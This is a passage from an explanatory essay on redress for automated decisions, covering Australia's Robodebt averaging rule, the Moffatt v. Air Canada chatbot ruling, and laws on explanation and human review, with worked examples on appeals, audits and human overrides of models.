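Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover welfare overpayments, failed at nearly all of these steps. Pilots began in 2015, and the scheme ran for about four years after its full online launch in September 2016. It used a simple automated rule, not machine learning. The Royal Commission that investigated it called it "a system of business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that this simplicity made the harm entirely predictable.

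The Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes how the rule worked:

1. A computer compared the income that people had declared while on benefits with the income that their employers had reported to the tax office.
2. If the figures differed, the department told the person to go online and explain why.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's total, the computer spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
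4. If the average for a fortnight was more than a person could earn on full benefits, the department assumed that it had overpaid. It then demanded the money back and could add a 10% penalty.

In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each. She then finds a job, leaves benefits and earns $2,000 in each of the year's other 13 fortnights. Averaging her $26,000 over the whole year gives $1,000 a fortnight, and at that income the benefit would be only $50. The system calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights she received benefits and bills her for $5,850, although she owes nothing.

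Averaging would have been right for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Australian law based their benefits on what they actually earned each fortnight, so that they would get help when they needed it.

Before Robodebt, officers had examined about 20,000 files with mismatched incomes a year, contacting the recipients and, if necessary, their employers. Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to prove the error. They had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had closed. The department left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters to push people online, and its debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated.

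Many people never received the letters, which went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

### Why complaints did not stop it

By January 2017, the press was full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, including a report of a young man's suicide. The country's main welfare organisation had also written to the minister to explain why averaging was inaccurate. The government nevertheless kept using it until November 2019. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, several checks failed:

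- Ministers attacked the critics and maintained that the way of calculating debts had not changed.
- The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was legal. Officials gave him a weak legal opinion and an untrue explanation, and his report of April 2017 did not raise the question. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.
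- Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won, because an average alone cannot prove a debt. The department corrected their cases but otherwise ignored the rulings. It did not appeal, which would have brought the question before a higher level of the tribunal. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.
- In August 2018, outside lawyers advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Nobody asked them to finish the advice or acted on it.
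- When a recipient took the government to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case before the court could rule.

The tribunal reversed individual debts, but its rulings did not apply to people with the same kind of debt who had not appealed. That changed only when a court declared, in another recipient's case, that averaged income could not establish a debt. In May 2020, the government announced refunds, which came to $746 million for some 381,000 people, or just under $2,000 each on average. It also wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. An Australian Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that about 433,000 people had received illegitimate debts.

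The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that departments tell people in plain language when they use automated decisions, offer a clear path to review, and publish the rules behind those decisions for experts to examine. Under its recommendations, departments would generally not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, officials would tell senior staff about important tribunal rulings, and the tribunal's successor would publish those rulings. The report also recommends that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

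iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government agreed to consider a legal framework for automated decisions. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member who had criticised averaging while the Robodebt scheme was running, assesses the later reforms in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He finds that they protect individuals better, but that their potential to protect large groups from harm is untested. A more pessimistic opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes newer automated assessments in which a reviewer can only order the system to decide again. If that is accurate, people can win a review and still get the same result.

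Correcting similar cases would be harder for the insurer than it was for the Australian government. Anyone who read Robodebt's rule could find its flaw, and the objection to averaging applied to every debt based on an average alone. The insurer's model contains no written rule about tractors, so to find other wrong refusals, the insurer has to search for claims that resemble the farmer's and investigate them.

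### Responsibility for a chatbot's statements

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), one person obtained redress through the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline gave no refund.

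Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. This was negligent misrepresentation, an existing legal claim, so no special law on AI was needed.

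The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. Human reviewers can make mistakes too. The fares and charges listed in the decision give damages of $670.88, so the tribunal appears to have made two arithmetic errors.

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which many customers would not have kept. The tribunal's order still came 15 months after Moffatt first asked for a refund. A year before the order, an employee had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. An update could protect later customers, but the tribunal did not order the airline to look for earlier customers who had relied on the same answer.

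### Legal rights to explanation and review

Moffatt could point to a false statement, but someone who is refused a loan or an insurance payment may not know what went wrong. Four laws address this problem: Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Article 86 of the EU AI Act, and Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 (2026).

| Law | Decisions it covers | What people can get | Start date |
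|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions made solely by automated means | Human intervention and a chance to give their view and contest the decision | May 2018 |
| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest it | February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on most types of high-risk system in Annex III | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026, with little practical effect yet |
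| Colorado's act | Decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, credit and insurance that a system materially influenced | An explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data and, within limits, human review | January 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The farmer could use Article 22 if the model refused the claim by itself. If a claims handler had signed the refusal, the insurer could argue that the decision was not solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it easier for companies to rely on the contract exception.

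The UK has already loosened its version of Article 22. Organisations may now make solely automated decisions on most legal grounds if they provide the safeguards in the table. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision, but not to a review of it. The amended EU AI Act's *Article 113* does not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying the systems it covers as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so it will probably be hard to use before then. Even after that date, it would probably not help the farmer, because the insurer's fraud model is unlikely to be high-risk.

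Colorado's act has the most detailed definition of human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the system's output and not simply default to it. This covers much of what human seniority requires, though the definition does not mention time. However, companies have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". People can correct wrong facts about themselves but cannot demand that a score or prediction be corrected. The act covers insurance claims but excludes some fraud-prevention technology, so the farmer might have no rights under it either.

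The act also leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general and gives individuals no right to sue under it. It replaces a broader law and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The National Law Review reports that a federal court suspended enforcement of the earlier law on 27 April 2026. LawFuel reports that the suspension also covers the new act until 14 days after the court rules on a request that xAI has yet to file. Companies could therefore have duties from January that nobody can enforce for some time.

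None of these provisions requires an organisation that corrects one decision to look for others with the same error.

### Why appeals mislead as a measure of error

There is little published data on how often people use these rights, and even complete figures on appeals would be easy to misread. Suppose the insurer refuses 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrongly. Suppose also that 10% of the wrongly refused customers and 1% of the others appeal, and that the reviewers make no mistakes.

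| | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| Refusals overturned | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The true error rate among the insurer's refusals is 5%. Reviewers overturn 34% of the refusals they see, which amounts to 0.5% of all refusals. A journalist might take the 34% as the error rate, which is about seven times too high, and the insurer might cite the 0.5%, which is ten times too low. Even with perfect review, 450 of the 500 errors remain because reviewers never see them.

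The share of successful appeals can also change when the model does not. If a simpler form led 40% of wrongly refused customers and 10% of the others to appeal, there would be 1,150 appeals and 200 reversals. The share would fall from 34% to 17%, which might look like an improvement in the model, but the model would be the same and appeals would correct four times as many errors. If reviewers instead deferred to the model and reversed only 10 of the 50 wrong refusals originally appealed, the share would fall to 7% and redress would be worse.

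A random audit avoids these problems because it does not depend on who complains. Suppose investigators re-examine 400 of the 10,000 refusals, chosen at random, and find 20 errors. The estimated error rate is then 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 8%. The insurer can also use the audit to judge its appeals process. The audit implies that roughly 300 to 770 of the refusals were wrong, so the 50 successful appeals corrected between about 6% and 17% of them.

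An audit can also show where the errors are. If 40 of the 400 refusals concerned tractors and 12 of those were wrong, the insurer could expect about 300 errors among its roughly 1,000 refused tractor claims. Re-examining all of those claims would correct six times as many errors as the appeals did, including errors that affected customers who never complained.

The auditors have to gather evidence themselves, because they could repeat the model's mistake if they read the same file and see its recommendation. They may also miss facts that only the customer knows, so an audit can't replace appeals.

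### Should people be able to overrule a more accurate system?

Giving human reviewers the final say can add errors. Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 claims and reviewers reverse 100 of its decisions. If 30 of those 100 decisions were wrong, the reviewers correct 30 errors and create 70 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 90. For yes-or-no decisions, overruling the model reduces errors only if more than half of the reversals are right. This is harder to achieve when the model is more accurate.

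The researcher Ben Green, quoted in *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), also objects that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them, so their presence makes faulty systems look legitimate. He would instead rely mainly on institutions to oversee algorithms.

One reply is that a person may have information that the system lacks. The farmer might explain that an old photograph, which seems to show earlier damage, is of a different tractor. A model that is more accurate than a claims handler when both have only the original file may be less accurate than a handler who has heard this explanation. The insurer can test the reply by having one group of handlers decide a random sample of appeals from the original files and another group decide the same appeals with the customers' new evidence. If the second group is no more accurate, the reply fails for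 those claims.

The argument from authority concerns who is entitled to decide. The Australian parliament had based benefits on actual fortnightly income, so officials had no right to substitute an average, however often the average gave the correct amount. Evidence can still show whether reviewers have authority in practice. They lack it if they never reverse the wrong recommendations planted to test them, or if the software blocks them when they try.

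Accountability means someone has to answer for a decision and put it right. A human reviewer does not guarantee this, and Cockburn warns that organisations can use one to "launder accountability". One example is the Uber employee who bore the liability for the test car's crash. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal held the airline responsible without needing to find an employee who had approved the chatbot's answer. Whether someone ought to answer for a decision is a moral and legal question, but researchers could test whether organisations that have to pay for their errors correct them faster.

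The case for giving a human the final say is weakest when an employee routinely rechecks the data the model used, especially since automation bias makes people miss the model's errors. The case is stronger when a customer brings new evidence, or when the decision is whether to change or stop the whole system. A minister who stopped Robodebt's income averaging would have helped hundreds of thousands of people, far more than the one person helped when a reviewer cancelled a bill.

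Ministers and senior officials had the authority to stop Robodebt throughout, and by early 2017 they also had enough information and time to do so. They chose to defend it until court cases forced them to change course. Human oversight of a system protects the people it harms only if someone outside the organisation can make the overseers act.
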